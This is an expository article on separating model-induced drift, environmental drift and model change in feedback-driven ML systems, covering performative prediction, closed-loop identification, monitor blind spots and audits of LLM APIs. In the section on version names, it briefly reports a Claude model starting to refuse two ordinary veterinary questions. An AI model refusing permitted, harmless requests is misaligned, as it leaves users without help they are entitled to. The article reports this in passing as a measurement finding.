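# Separating model-induced drift from environmental drift in AI systems with feedback

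## The feedback loop and the three causes of drift

Many machine-learning systems make predictions or choices about people, such as which video someone will watch, what price a customer will accept, or which answer will help. Engineers fit these systems to past data and assume that later data will come from much the same source, but often it doesn't. *Drift* is a lasting departure of a system's inputs, outputs or outcomes from an earlier recorded state. Operators run monitoring software to catch it because a model that was accurate on last year's data can be inaccurate on this year's.

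Some of this drift comes from the system itself. When a recommender puts a video at the top of the page, more people watch it, and those views then enter the recommender's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that alters the outcome. They call a prediction's causal influence on its target *performativity*. When a performative system's data drift, the world may have changed, the system may have changed its users, or the system may be behaving differently. The monitoring figures can look much the same in each case.

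### One turn of the loop

A video recommender, for example, takes a record of what a viewer has watched and produces a ranked row of videos. The viewer picks one, searches for something else, or closes the app, and the service logs the clicks and minutes watched. Engineers compare this week's figures with older ones and also use the log to train the next model, which then ranks videos for the same viewer.

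The system's output can enter this loop at several points. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, follow one case from start to finish and find five:

- who turns up at all (non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its later data come only from the people it already served well);
- the person's actual characteristics, such as a political opinion after months of selected news;
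- the recorded features, such as a credit score that rises when a borrower repays;
- the outcome, as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default;
- the training set, since a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan.

These effects also appear at different times. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an effect on outcomes shows in the same time step, while an effect on who turns up shows later. Seeing no change in the first month after launch is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't change its users.

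Feedback can pull events towards the prediction or push them away from it. The recommended video is a *self-fulfilling* case, since prominent display makes the predicted click more likely. Traffic forecasts can be *self-defeating*, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that might have saved the patient, whereas a forecast of readmission to hospital can trigger follow-up care that prevents it. Ordinary accuracy scores improve when the mortality forecast contributes to a death and worsen when the readmission forecast helps prevent a readmission, because the prevented readmission counts as a false alarm.

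*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) defines the two loops by frequency instead. A prediction about a case, correct or not, is self-fulfilling if it makes similar cases more common at the next step and self-defeating if it makes them rarer.

### The reference and the three causes

Engineers can identify drift only by comparing later states of the system with a recorded state, called the *reference*. The reference consists of data, the exact version of the model, and measurements of how that version behaved. If a team keeps the old data but no copy of the old model, it permanently loses the ability to make one of its comparisons.

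*Environmental drift* is drift that would have happened even if the operator had never deployed the system. *Model-induced drift* is drift in people's behaviour or outcomes caused by the system's outputs. *Model change* is a change in the system's output for the same input, whether from new weights (the numbers learned in training), a reworded prompt, altered settings or different infrastructure.

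| System | Environmental drift | Model-induced drift | Model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recommender | A televised contest makes people want cooking videos | Months of prominent cooking videos give viewers the habit | A new ranking model places cooking higher for the same viewing history |
| Price-setter | A cold winter raises demand for heaters | Frequent discounts lead customers to wait for the next one | After an update, the software quotes a higher price in the same conditions |
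| Writing assistant | A new law brings a wave of questions about it | Users pick up the assistant's phrasing and type it back | Revised standing instructions make answers to the same questions shorter |

One cause of drift can lead to another. For example, introducing a new ranking model is a model change. If the new model shows more cooking content and viewers form a habit of watching it, that habit is model-induced drift, and it may persist after a return to the old model.

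Faulty data recording can look like any of these kinds of drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the process that generates the data from changes in how the data pipeline turns that process into recorded features. A broken logging script can change every chart even when the viewers, the world and the model have not changed, so it makes sense to rule out recording faults first.

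Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Model-induced drift is also called *performative drift* and, in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025), by the older name *prediction-induced drift*. Environmental drift is also called *intrinsic* or *exogenous* drift. Many authors use *endogenous* for model-induced drift, but recent causal work uses the word differently. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) describe data with a set of equations, each of which gives one variable's value from its causes and some outside noise. They call drift endogenous when one of these equations changes, whatever changed it. A patient who grows resistant to a drug would count, even if no predictive model was involved. A triage system that alters which patients come to a hospital could produce what they call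 exogenous drift, because it changes a variable at the root of the causal diagram and leaves the equations unchanged.

The main example is a video service where cooking videos took 20% of the watch time on the reference date and take 30% today. Any of the recommender's three entries in the table could explain the ten-point rise, alone or together with the others. Pagan and colleagues point out that the time people spend on an item depends on what the recommender showed them, even if their interests have not changed, so the 30% does not measure taste.

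### Notation: the distribution map, sensitivity and stability

The symbol θ stands for the deployed model, which in the simplest case is a list of parameters. The *distribution map* D assigns to each model the distribution of the data that arise when the operator deploys it. Under model θ, cases z = (x, y), with inputs x and outcomes y, have distribution D(θ). Standard machine-learning theory instead uses a single fixed distribution for all models. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deployment in causal terms as an intervention. One of its examples is the property site Zillow, whose house-price predictions affect sale prices.

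How strongly the data respond to the model is the *sensitivity* ε. The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right side is the distance between the two models' parameters. W, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a minute of viewing went to cooking, W is the difference between the shares of "yes" in the two distributions. Suppose engineers raise one ranking weight by 0.5 and, with the rest of the world held still, the cooking share goes from 20% to 30%. Then W is 0.10, and ε must be at least 0.10/0.5 = 0.2. If ε = 0, the model has no effect on the data. The value of ε depends on the units of θ, so comparing it between two differently built systems means very little.

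A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS ∈ argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)),

where Risk(θ, Q) is the average error of θ on data from Q. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an operator can check this directly: collect data under the current model, fit a new model to them, and see whether it does any better. If not, the current model is stable. They compare stable points to echo chambers, and the comparison is apt, because a stable model may have moved its users a long way. Some other model might even have a lower error on the data that it would itself bring about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that a system can have more than one stable point. A recommender could in principle settle at 30% cooking or at 60%, and at either level fresh data would give the engineers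 no reason to change it.

So far nothing outside the model moves. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add the outside world by mixing two sources of data at each time t:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

P_t is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and it can change over time for any reason. Its share of the data is the weight α_t, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose α_t is 0.5 on both dates and cooking starts at 20% of each half of the viewing. If a television contest raises cooking to 40% in the half that the recommender does not affect, the total becomes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%, with no contribution from the recommender. The stable model now shifts with P_t, and Lee and Zrnic work out when repeated retraining can keep up.

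The mixture simplifies by treating the world's influence and the model's influence as separate. But both can act on the same viewer, who may see the contest on television and then find the recommended cooking video harder to resist.

A more serious limitation is that D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, regardless of what came before. Habits take time to form, so a recommender can keep changing the data after its last update. The formula can't represent this. When θ and α_t are constant, only P_t can change the data, which implies that a recommender unchanged since the reference date caused none of the ten points.

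An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives some evidence of such memory. It used a *randomised comparison*, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system so that, on average, the groups differ only in the version they get. News, seasons and everything else in the environment affect both groups alike, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the system. Random assignment is essential because the groups might otherwise differ from the start. For example, doctors give gloomy forecasts to sicker patients, so worse outcomes would follow those forecasts even if the forecasts had no effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random for this reason.

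In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among users who came from the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). Their answers on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who came from the algorithmic feed, probably because, according to the researchers' analysis, people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to.

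If so, the data under a chronological feed depend on which feed people used earlier, and a map without memory cannot represent that dependence. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study randomly assigned the feed people used during it but not the one they had used before, and the two starting groups may have differed in other ways. Some researchers have extended the theory with *stateful* maps, in which today's data also depend on past deployments.

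For an assistant, even θ is hard to define. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes AI infrastructure in which text collections, tools, search indices and policies change together and generate one another's training and evaluation data. It replaces the single model with a state s_t that changes according to s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), where a_t is the action taken at time t. If users' documents are added to the assistant's search index, and the index then changes the assistant's answers, a change in what users write becomes a model change one step later.

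### Changed inputs and changed relations

Drift can occur in the inputs, P(x), or in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x). On a video service, the inputs change when more cooking fans sign up. The relation changes when viewers with a given viewing history start finishing cooking videos that such viewers used to abandon.

Either the model or the environment can cause both kinds of drift. Fybish and Susnjak give a model-induced example of each: a triage system changes which patients arrive but not what their symptoms mean, and a readmission warning prompts preventive care, which breaks the old link between a patient's features and the outcome. In the environment, an ageing population changes the inputs of a hospital model, and a recession can make borrowers with unchanged credit files default more often.

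The division also depends on what the operator records. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank whose model assigns high interest rates to risky applicants, which makes them more likely to default. If the inputs include only the applicants' financial features, the relation between inputs and default changes. If they also include the interest rate, that relation may stay the same, and the change appears as a shift in the distribution of rates. They also worry that the bank's customers change their payment patterns to get better results from the model, and recording the interest rate doesn't address that.

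### Why the cause matters

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners in five of the study's seven sessions found shifts easy to detect but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. This matters because each cause of drift needs a different repair.

If interest in cooking grew because of a television contest, the engineers should retrain on recent data, since the old data no longer reflect the audience's tastes. If a faulty update now ranks cooking higher, they should restore the earlier version or correct the setting. Retraining in that case would hide the fault by fitting a new model to data the fault had affected.

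If the recommender itself built the habit, recent data are a poor guide to what viewers originally wanted. The operator must first decide whether the effect is a fault. If it is, a repair would have to change what the system shows or what it aims at. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils may fail to graduate so that they can give those pupils extra help. The districts want these predictions to turn out wrong, so the effect needs no repair. A video service that did not intend to change viewers' habits, and that mistakes its own influence for a change in public taste, will fit the next model to the 30%. The new model may then show still more cooking, and next quarter's figures will seem to confirm that the engineers read their audience correctly.

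## Why logged data alone cannot show the cause

Suppose the video service gives each viewer a weekly score x, the minutes of cooking video they watched above the average viewer's total. Next week's score depends on how much of the interest lasts by itself, on what the recommender shows, and on chance:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise.

The recommender's output u(t) is the number of extra cooking videos on the viewer's home page in week t. Without these videos, a fraction a of the viewer's interest would remain after a week. Each extra video adds b minutes to the next week's viewing. The recommender follows a fixed rule, u = k·x with k = 0.5, so a viewer whose viewing is 100 minutes above average gets 50 extra videos.

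Putting the rule into the equation gives x(t+1) = (a + bk)·x(t) + noise, so the log depends on a and b only through the sum a + bk. If a = 0.9 and b = 0, the recommender has no influence and the sum is 0.9. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the recommender sustains the interest, but the sum is still 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.9. In both cases, a viewer at 100 minutes will on average be at 90 next week. The recommendations match too, because the rule computes them from x. Given the same chance events, the two logs would be identical no matter how many years of data the service kept.

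The table shows the expected score next week for a viewer who is at 100 minutes now. It also includes a world where recommendations weaken an interest that would otherwise grow.

| World | a | b | Rule in the log (k = 0.5) | No extra videos (k = 0) | Twice as many (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.9 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Recommender sustains interest | 0.7 | 0.4 | 90 | 70 | 110 |
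| Recommender dampens interest | 1.1 | −0.4 | 90 | 110 | 70 |

So an analyst can't determine even the sign of the influence from this log. Changing k would reveal large differences. After four weeks without the extra videos, 66 of the 100 minutes would remain if the recommender had no influence, and 24 if it had been sustaining the interest.

The same ambiguity affects drift. Suppose the recommender does sustain the interest, and next quarter's log gives a sum of 0.95. Interest may now last longer by itself, raising a to 0.75, which is environmental drift. Viewers may respond more strongly to recommendations, raising b to 0.5, a drift that would not have occurred without the system. Or engineers may have raised k to 0.625, which is a model change. The analyst can check for a model change by dividing u by x to get k, but cannot tell from the log whether a or b has risen.

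### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers worked on this problem decades before video recommenders existed. In a *closed loop*, a controller reads a process's output, such as a temperature, and adjusts its input, such as a valve. Estimating a process's equations from its records is called *system identification*. Engineers often have to do this while the controller is running, because turning it off would be dangerous or expensive.

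Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example with the same structure as the cooking equation. In the notation used here, if the pair (a, b) fits the data, then so does (a − γk, b + γ) for any number γ. Setting γ = 0.4 changes the parameters of the no-influence world into those of the world where the recommender sustains interest. They point out that knowing k does not settle which pair is correct, although knowing a from another source would.

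In another of their examples, the equations have longer memory, and a whole family of wrong models reproduces the records exactly as well as the right one. A model of viewer behaviour can therefore pass every test of fit and still have the cause wrong, and an analyst can't establish afterwards, from the data, that the data were sufficient to tell the right model from the wrong ones.

An outsider who sees less than the operator has more difficulty identifying the cause. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes a process whose strength of response engineers can determine in open loop, when they set the input themselves. Once the loop is closed, they cannot distinguish that strength from the controller's. An auditor who has the viewing figures but no record of the recommendations has much the same problem, because a, b and k are all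 unknown.

Feedback also causes a second problem, which is easy to confuse with this one. Some standard methods settle on a wrong answer even when the data could support the right one. A chance event that raises viewing this week also raises the number of recommendations, so the recommendations correlate with the noise. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that methods which ignore the feedback can therefore miss the true system even with infinite data. Simple correlation can also return the controller's rule backwards. In the cooking log, x divided by u is always 2, which a careless analyst could take to mean that each recommended video produces two minutes of viewing. The ratio is just 1/k, and it would also be 2 in the no-influence world.

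Such an error can look convincing. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives students 10,000 measurements from a closed loop whose true equations are available for comparison. Spectral analysis, a common method, produces a false peak in the estimated response, with a narrow margin of uncertainty. A method that models the noise properly comes very close to the true response on the same data.

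Better statistics can correct that error, but they can't resolve the ambiguity between a and b. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, if the maximum-likelihood method (choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable) cannot identify a system from its inputs and outputs, no other method using the same measurements will. Different data does help, for instance from a period when the operator alternated between two values of k. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung had already derived exact conditions for identifiability under a fixed, noise-free linear rule with no outside input in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (1975).

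### Identifiability and overlap

The ambiguity mostly remains in real recommenders, which are more complex than the toy equation's single multiplication by 0.5. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* extends the problem to any *deterministic* model, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input.

The setting has a person with features x, a prediction ŷ = f(x), and an outcome y that depends on both. The quantity of interest is

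M(x, ŷ) = E[y | x, do(ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely looking up the people who happened to receive ŷ. M is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possibility for it.

Proposition 3 of the paper is that M cannot be identified from data logged under a deterministic model f, provided that predictions affect outcomes and can take more than one value. The proof uses an alternative function, h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)), which depends only on the features x. In every logged case ŷ equals f(x), so h and M agree. But under h, changing someone's prediction would have no effect on the outcome. The logged data are therefore equally consistent with predictions affecting outcomes and with predictions having no effect.

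The logged data lacks *overlap*, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each output being compared. Suppose a lender's model always assigns applicants with a certain credit file an interest rate of 12%. To learn how a rate of 8% would change their chance of default, the lender needs some applicants with that file who paid 8%. Its log contains none, and adding more applicants at 12% would not help. The applicants who did pay 8% had better files, which might explain their better repayment.

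The same paper tests this on census records, with real features and simulated outcomes. The simulated outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus α times the prediction, where α is the strength of the prediction's influence. The predictions came from a deterministic linear model fitted to the original data. The researchers then fitted a model of the outcome to 200,000 cases with the predictions recorded, and it attributed all of the outcome to the prediction and none to the features. When they left the predictions out, the fitted model attributed everything to the features. Both models fitted their data, but both were wrong because the outcome depended on the features and the prediction together. The model fitted with the predictions also did worse than the one fitted without them when the researchers switched to a new predictor.

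Recording a system's outputs is necessary for measuring their effect but not sufficient. This requirement rules out a good deal of existing data because, according to the paper, benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions that people received. The impossibility result applies when outputs are deterministic and nothing further is assumed about how features and predictions act. Logs can suffice under extra conditions, such as some randomness in the outputs.

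### A model update that looks like a change in the world

Engineers often watch P(y | x), the relation between features and outcomes, and treat a change in it as *concept drift*, a sign that the world now works differently. When predictions affect outcomes, that relation depends on the deployed model:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | ŷ, x) P(ŷ | x) dŷ.

The factor P(ŷ | x) is the model. If the lender updates it, applicants with unchanged files get different interest rates. Someone watching only files and defaults would then see concept drift, even though borrowers respond to any given rate as before.

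Proposition 1 of *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* gives upper and lower bounds on how much a model's error rises when the deployed predictor changes. Suppose the prediction's effect on the outcome is linear with strength α, and an analyst fits the best possible model h to data collected under one deterministic predictor. The operator then deploys another. Let d² be the mean squared difference between the two predictors' outputs over the population. For squared error, the bounds are equal, and h's error rises by exactly α²d².

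If α = 0.5 and d² = 0.04, the two predictors typically differ by 0.2, the square root of 0.04. Half of that difference passes into the outcomes, moving them by about 0.1. Squaring this shift gives a rise in error of 0.01, which equals 0.5² × 0.04.

A team can work out α from a rise in error only if nothing else changed. If the team kept both predictors, it can compute d² by running them on the same cases, observe that the error rose by 0.01, and solve for α = 0.5. But a recession that moved outcomes by a typical 0.1, in a way the features did not predict, would also raise the error by 0.01, even if the predictor had no influence. The formula also assumes that the model leaves the mix of people unchanged and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome. The second assumption would be doubtful for videos that friends send each other.

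### Alarms that stop while the influence continues

Retraining can make drift disappear from the charts without removing its cause. Suppose engineers forecast that cooking will take a share θ of watch time, the recommender fills home pages to match, and the actual share is then 15% + 0.5θ. Cooking took 20% on the reference date, before launch, so the engineers first forecast 20%, and the share becomes 15% + 10% = 25%. They retrain on the new data, forecast 25%, and get 27.5%. Over the following months the share rises to 28.75%, then 29.4%, and settles at 30%, where the forecast matches the outcome and the model is performatively stable.

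The monthly changes are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6 percentage points. An alarm that triggers on a month-to-month change of at least one percentage point would sound three times and then stop. Half of the 30% still depends on the recommender at that stage, because cooking would take 15% if the forecast were zero.

This can happen with other numbers too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem showing that, if the error function is well-behaved and the model affects the data weakly enough, retraining converges to a single stable model. The distance to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, which is one half in the cooking example. As successive models become more alike, so do the data they produce, and a monitor that compares successive periods finds smaller and smaller differences. Without the theorem's assumptions, retraining may never converge.

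A team can avoid part of this trap by keeping the pre-launch data as a permanent reference. Its chart would then keep showing a ten-point gap. But a television contest that permanently raised interest in cooking would produce the same gap, so the fixed reference can reveal drift without identifying its cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that data collected at the stable point generally carry no information about how any other model would perform after deployment.

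### Accuracy that rises after launch

In the same example, the forecast was off by 5 points in the first month, then 2.5, then 1.25. The error shrank because the audience was moving towards the forecast, but on a performance chart this looks like a model learning what the audience wants.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate *learning*, which is fitting the data as they are, from *steering*, which is changing the data so that the predictions fit. If φ is the old model and θ the new one, the new model's error after launch is

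Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's error on the old model's data, so it measures learning. The bracketed term is the change in error due to the change in the data, so it measures steering.

Suppose viewers finish 60% of the cooking videos they start, and the old model correctly predicts 0.6. Its average squared error is 0.24, the lowest possible for a single forecast, since each viewer either finishes or doesn't. The new model predicts 0.9, which gives an error of 0.33 on the old data. But the service promotes videos with high predictions so heavily that viewers start finishing 90% of them, and the new model's error falls to 0.09. The new model now looks much better than the old one, although it predicted the original audience's behavior less accurately. Its final error of 0.09 is the sum of a learning term, its 0.33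 error on the old data, and a steering term, the −0.24 change caused by the promotion.

An operator can compute both numbers by running the new model over the old log before launch and measuring its error again after launch. A large fall in error is a reason to suspect steering but does not prove it, because the decomposition assumes that only the model changed between the two datasets. If the television contest had raised the completion rate to 90%, the new model would have scored 0.09 without influencing anyone.

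A system's influence can also lower its accuracy, as with the readmission warnings. A hospital that judged the warnings by accuracy might withdraw them just as they were starting to help.

### Before-and-after comparisons

The most natural response to these problems is to compare the month after a launch with the month before. The observed change then has two parts:

after with the model − before = (after with the model − after without it) + (after without it − before).

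The first bracket is the effect of launching the model, and the second is the effect of everything else that happened. Both contain "after without it", which nobody observed. Suppose the logs show that the cooking share rose from 20% to 30%. The launch contributed four points if the share would have reached 26% without it, or twelve if the share would have fallen to 18%, and the logs are the same in both cases.

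Fybish and Susnjak distinguish the effects of an ageing population from those of care that a model triggers. These effects can offset each other. Suppose a hospital's readmission rate is 20% before it introduces a model. Over the following year, ageing raises the rate by two percentage points, and follow-up care prompted by the model's warnings lowers it by three. The rate falls by only one point overall, which understates the benefit of the follow-up care by two thirds.

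A longer record from before the launch helps the analyst project steady trends and seasonal patterns forward, but it does not help with a sudden event in the launch month. The timing of launches can also bias the comparison. If a team retrains whenever an alarm sounds, the comparison is weakest when the team most wants an answer, because new models will launch in months when something was already changing.

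The same objection applies to changing k in the cooking equation. Doubling k would raise the sum from 0.9 to 1.1 if the recommender sustains interest and leave it at 0.9 if it has no influence. But the analyst can tell these cases apart only by assuming that a did not change in the same week.

### A changed mechanism that input monitors missed

Common monitors can miss drift entirely because they track only the inputs. Operators favour them because inputs are available immediately, whereas outcomes such as loan defaults may take months.

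Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, fitted equations to a survey on mental health among technology workers, generated artificial respondents from the equations, and had a classifier predict who had sought treatment. Then they halved the strength of the link between "my mental health interferes with my work" and seeking treatment, in 20 steps. The change was meant to represent people having the same difficulties as before but increasingly dealing with them alone.

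The classifier's precision, the proportion of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It fell consistently below the researchers' limit of 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker, though that point varied from 21% to 44% across repeated runs.

Three monitors compared the new data with the old, and none gave a reliable alarm. The first, which measures how well a compressed summary of the old data reproduces the new data, never triggered. The second, a distance measure across all 22 inputs (Jensen–Shannon divergence), exceeded its threshold at 14 of the 21 measurements, including one where the link had weakened by only 5%. The third, a statistical test for differences between samples (Kolmogorov–Smirnov), gave scattered low values. The change did not alter the inputs' distributions, so none of these alerts was a response to it.

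Monitoring the outcomes worked better. When a detector received every outcome immediately, it first triggered when the link was 15% weaker. With outcomes a week late, it triggered at 25%, and with outcomes a month late, it did not trigger before the simulation ended.

The researchers changed only the relation between inputs and outcome, so a monitor of inputs had nothing to detect. They also made the change by hand, with no feedback from the classifier to the respondents. The result is therefore evidence that input monitors can miss a changed relation, whatever the cause, but it doesn't test how they behave when a model changes its own users. In a recommender, an input monitor might eventually detect a change in users' habits, because this week's viewing is next week's input.

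### What passive monitoring does establish

Passive data can still show that a change occurred and how large it was in total. With enough cases, an analyst can be confident that the cooking share rose by ten points and that chance alone did not produce the rise. In the cooking equation, the log determines k and the sum a + bk very precisely. If the analyst assumes that recommendations never put viewers off and that interest never reverses from week to week, the log also limits b, the size of the influence, to between 0 and 1.8, a range that includes no effect.

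Monitoring can also show whether the drift is in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If viewers with the same logged history and the same recommendations now finish more cooking videos, a new ranking can't have directly caused that increase. But it could have caused it indirectly, by changing habits that the logged history doesn't capture.

Timing is probably the most useful of the three, because it can rule out a cause. If the cooking share began to rise on 3 March and the new ranking model went live on 20 March, the launch did not start the rise. The version already running on 3 March might still have started it, by gradually changing users' habits.

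## Checking whether the model itself has changed

Model change is the only cause of drift that engineers can test for without involving users. They send the system the inputs it received on the reference date and check whether its outputs have changed. These stored inputs stay the same even if the world and the audience have changed since then. It makes sense to run this check first because it often costs less than a dollar, and finding a fault may make an experiment on users unnecessary.

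### Rerunning stored inputs

The team stores a set of typical inputs with the outputs the system gave on the reference date, then reruns those inputs regularly, say every night, with the same settings.

If the system is deterministic, any difference in its outputs for the same input means the model has changed. Language models are harder to check because they usually pick each *token* (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, partly because a server processes many requests together and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic.

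The team therefore has to find out how often an unchanged model gives a different answer when asked the same question again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT versions from 2023 in which the same version, asked again, gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If the usual rate is 7%, a rerun in which 7% of the answers differ is not evidence that the model has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times.

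With several answers per prompt from each date, the team can use a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two sets of samples plausibly came from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Their distance between the old and new answers is, apart from scaling,

distance = (old–old agreement) + (new–new agreement) − 2 × (old–new agreement).

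Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6, whereas an unchanged model would give about zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the team pools the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recomputes the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give 6 or more, the team concludes that the model changed.

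At that threshold, an unchanged model sets off a false alarm in about 5% of tests, or about 18 a year for a nightly check. A scheduled check needs a stricter threshold or a second run to confirm each alarm.

### What can change under one version name

A model's version name may stay the same while any of these changes:

- the *system prompt*, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model;
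- default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers;
- the retrieval index, from which the system looks up documents;
- the tools the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator;
- safety filters that block some requests or answers;
- *quantisation*, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save money;
- routing, which decides which server or model handles a request;
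- the serving software, which can have bugs.

Providers can point some version names at updated models, so the same name doesn't guarantee the same weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes testing ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

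A model's behavior can also change under a name that is supposed to be fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model, and Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Between June and August, the model began refusing two veterinary questions. A separate safety filter might explain this without any change to the weights.

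Single reruns are weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure. But random sampling can also produce one failure.

### Tests of commercial services

Many companies use language models through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send requests to a provider's servers, so they can't inspect the model itself. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints* (one provider's service for one model) from nine providers. The providers said each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's original. Some differed from it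 as much as an entirely different language model would.

Each audit cost less than a dollar. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It could also detect that a model had been trained on computer code when the prompts asked it to continue Wikipedia paragraphs, so the prompts need not match the subject of the change. That may not hold for a safety filter, which can leave most inputs untouched.

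Later methods made continuous monitoring affordable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and in laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of additional training. The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. They counted a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, but they could not confirm the changes with providers. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two declined to give details.

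That method needs an API that reveals probabilities, and most don't. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead look for prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely start of the reply. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the reply then always begins with the same token. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

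Whether such a test is too sensitive depends on what the auditor wants to know. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in their temperatures and default prompts, so the paper raised the alarm threshold until none of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would often trigger it. At that threshold, with 200 requests, its adaptation of Gao and colleagues' test had zero power to detect a provider that substituted 10% of answers. API-TAIL's own method had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, but zero in one.

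A team looking for drift has a simpler problem because it wants to detect a new temperature or default prompt, which both count as model changes. It can therefore compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior and keep the more sensitive threshold.

### Anthropic's post-mortems

These tests can show that something changed but not what. Developers can look inside their own systems, though they may still take weeks to find the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025:

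- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and 16% at the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers.
- A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it.

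Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The small share of bad requests would also have made the fault hard to detect by rerunning fixed inputs. With 25 prompts and ten answers each, a fault affecting 16% of requests would spoil about 40 of the 250 answers, but one affecting 0.8% would spoil about two, which would probably go unnoticed.

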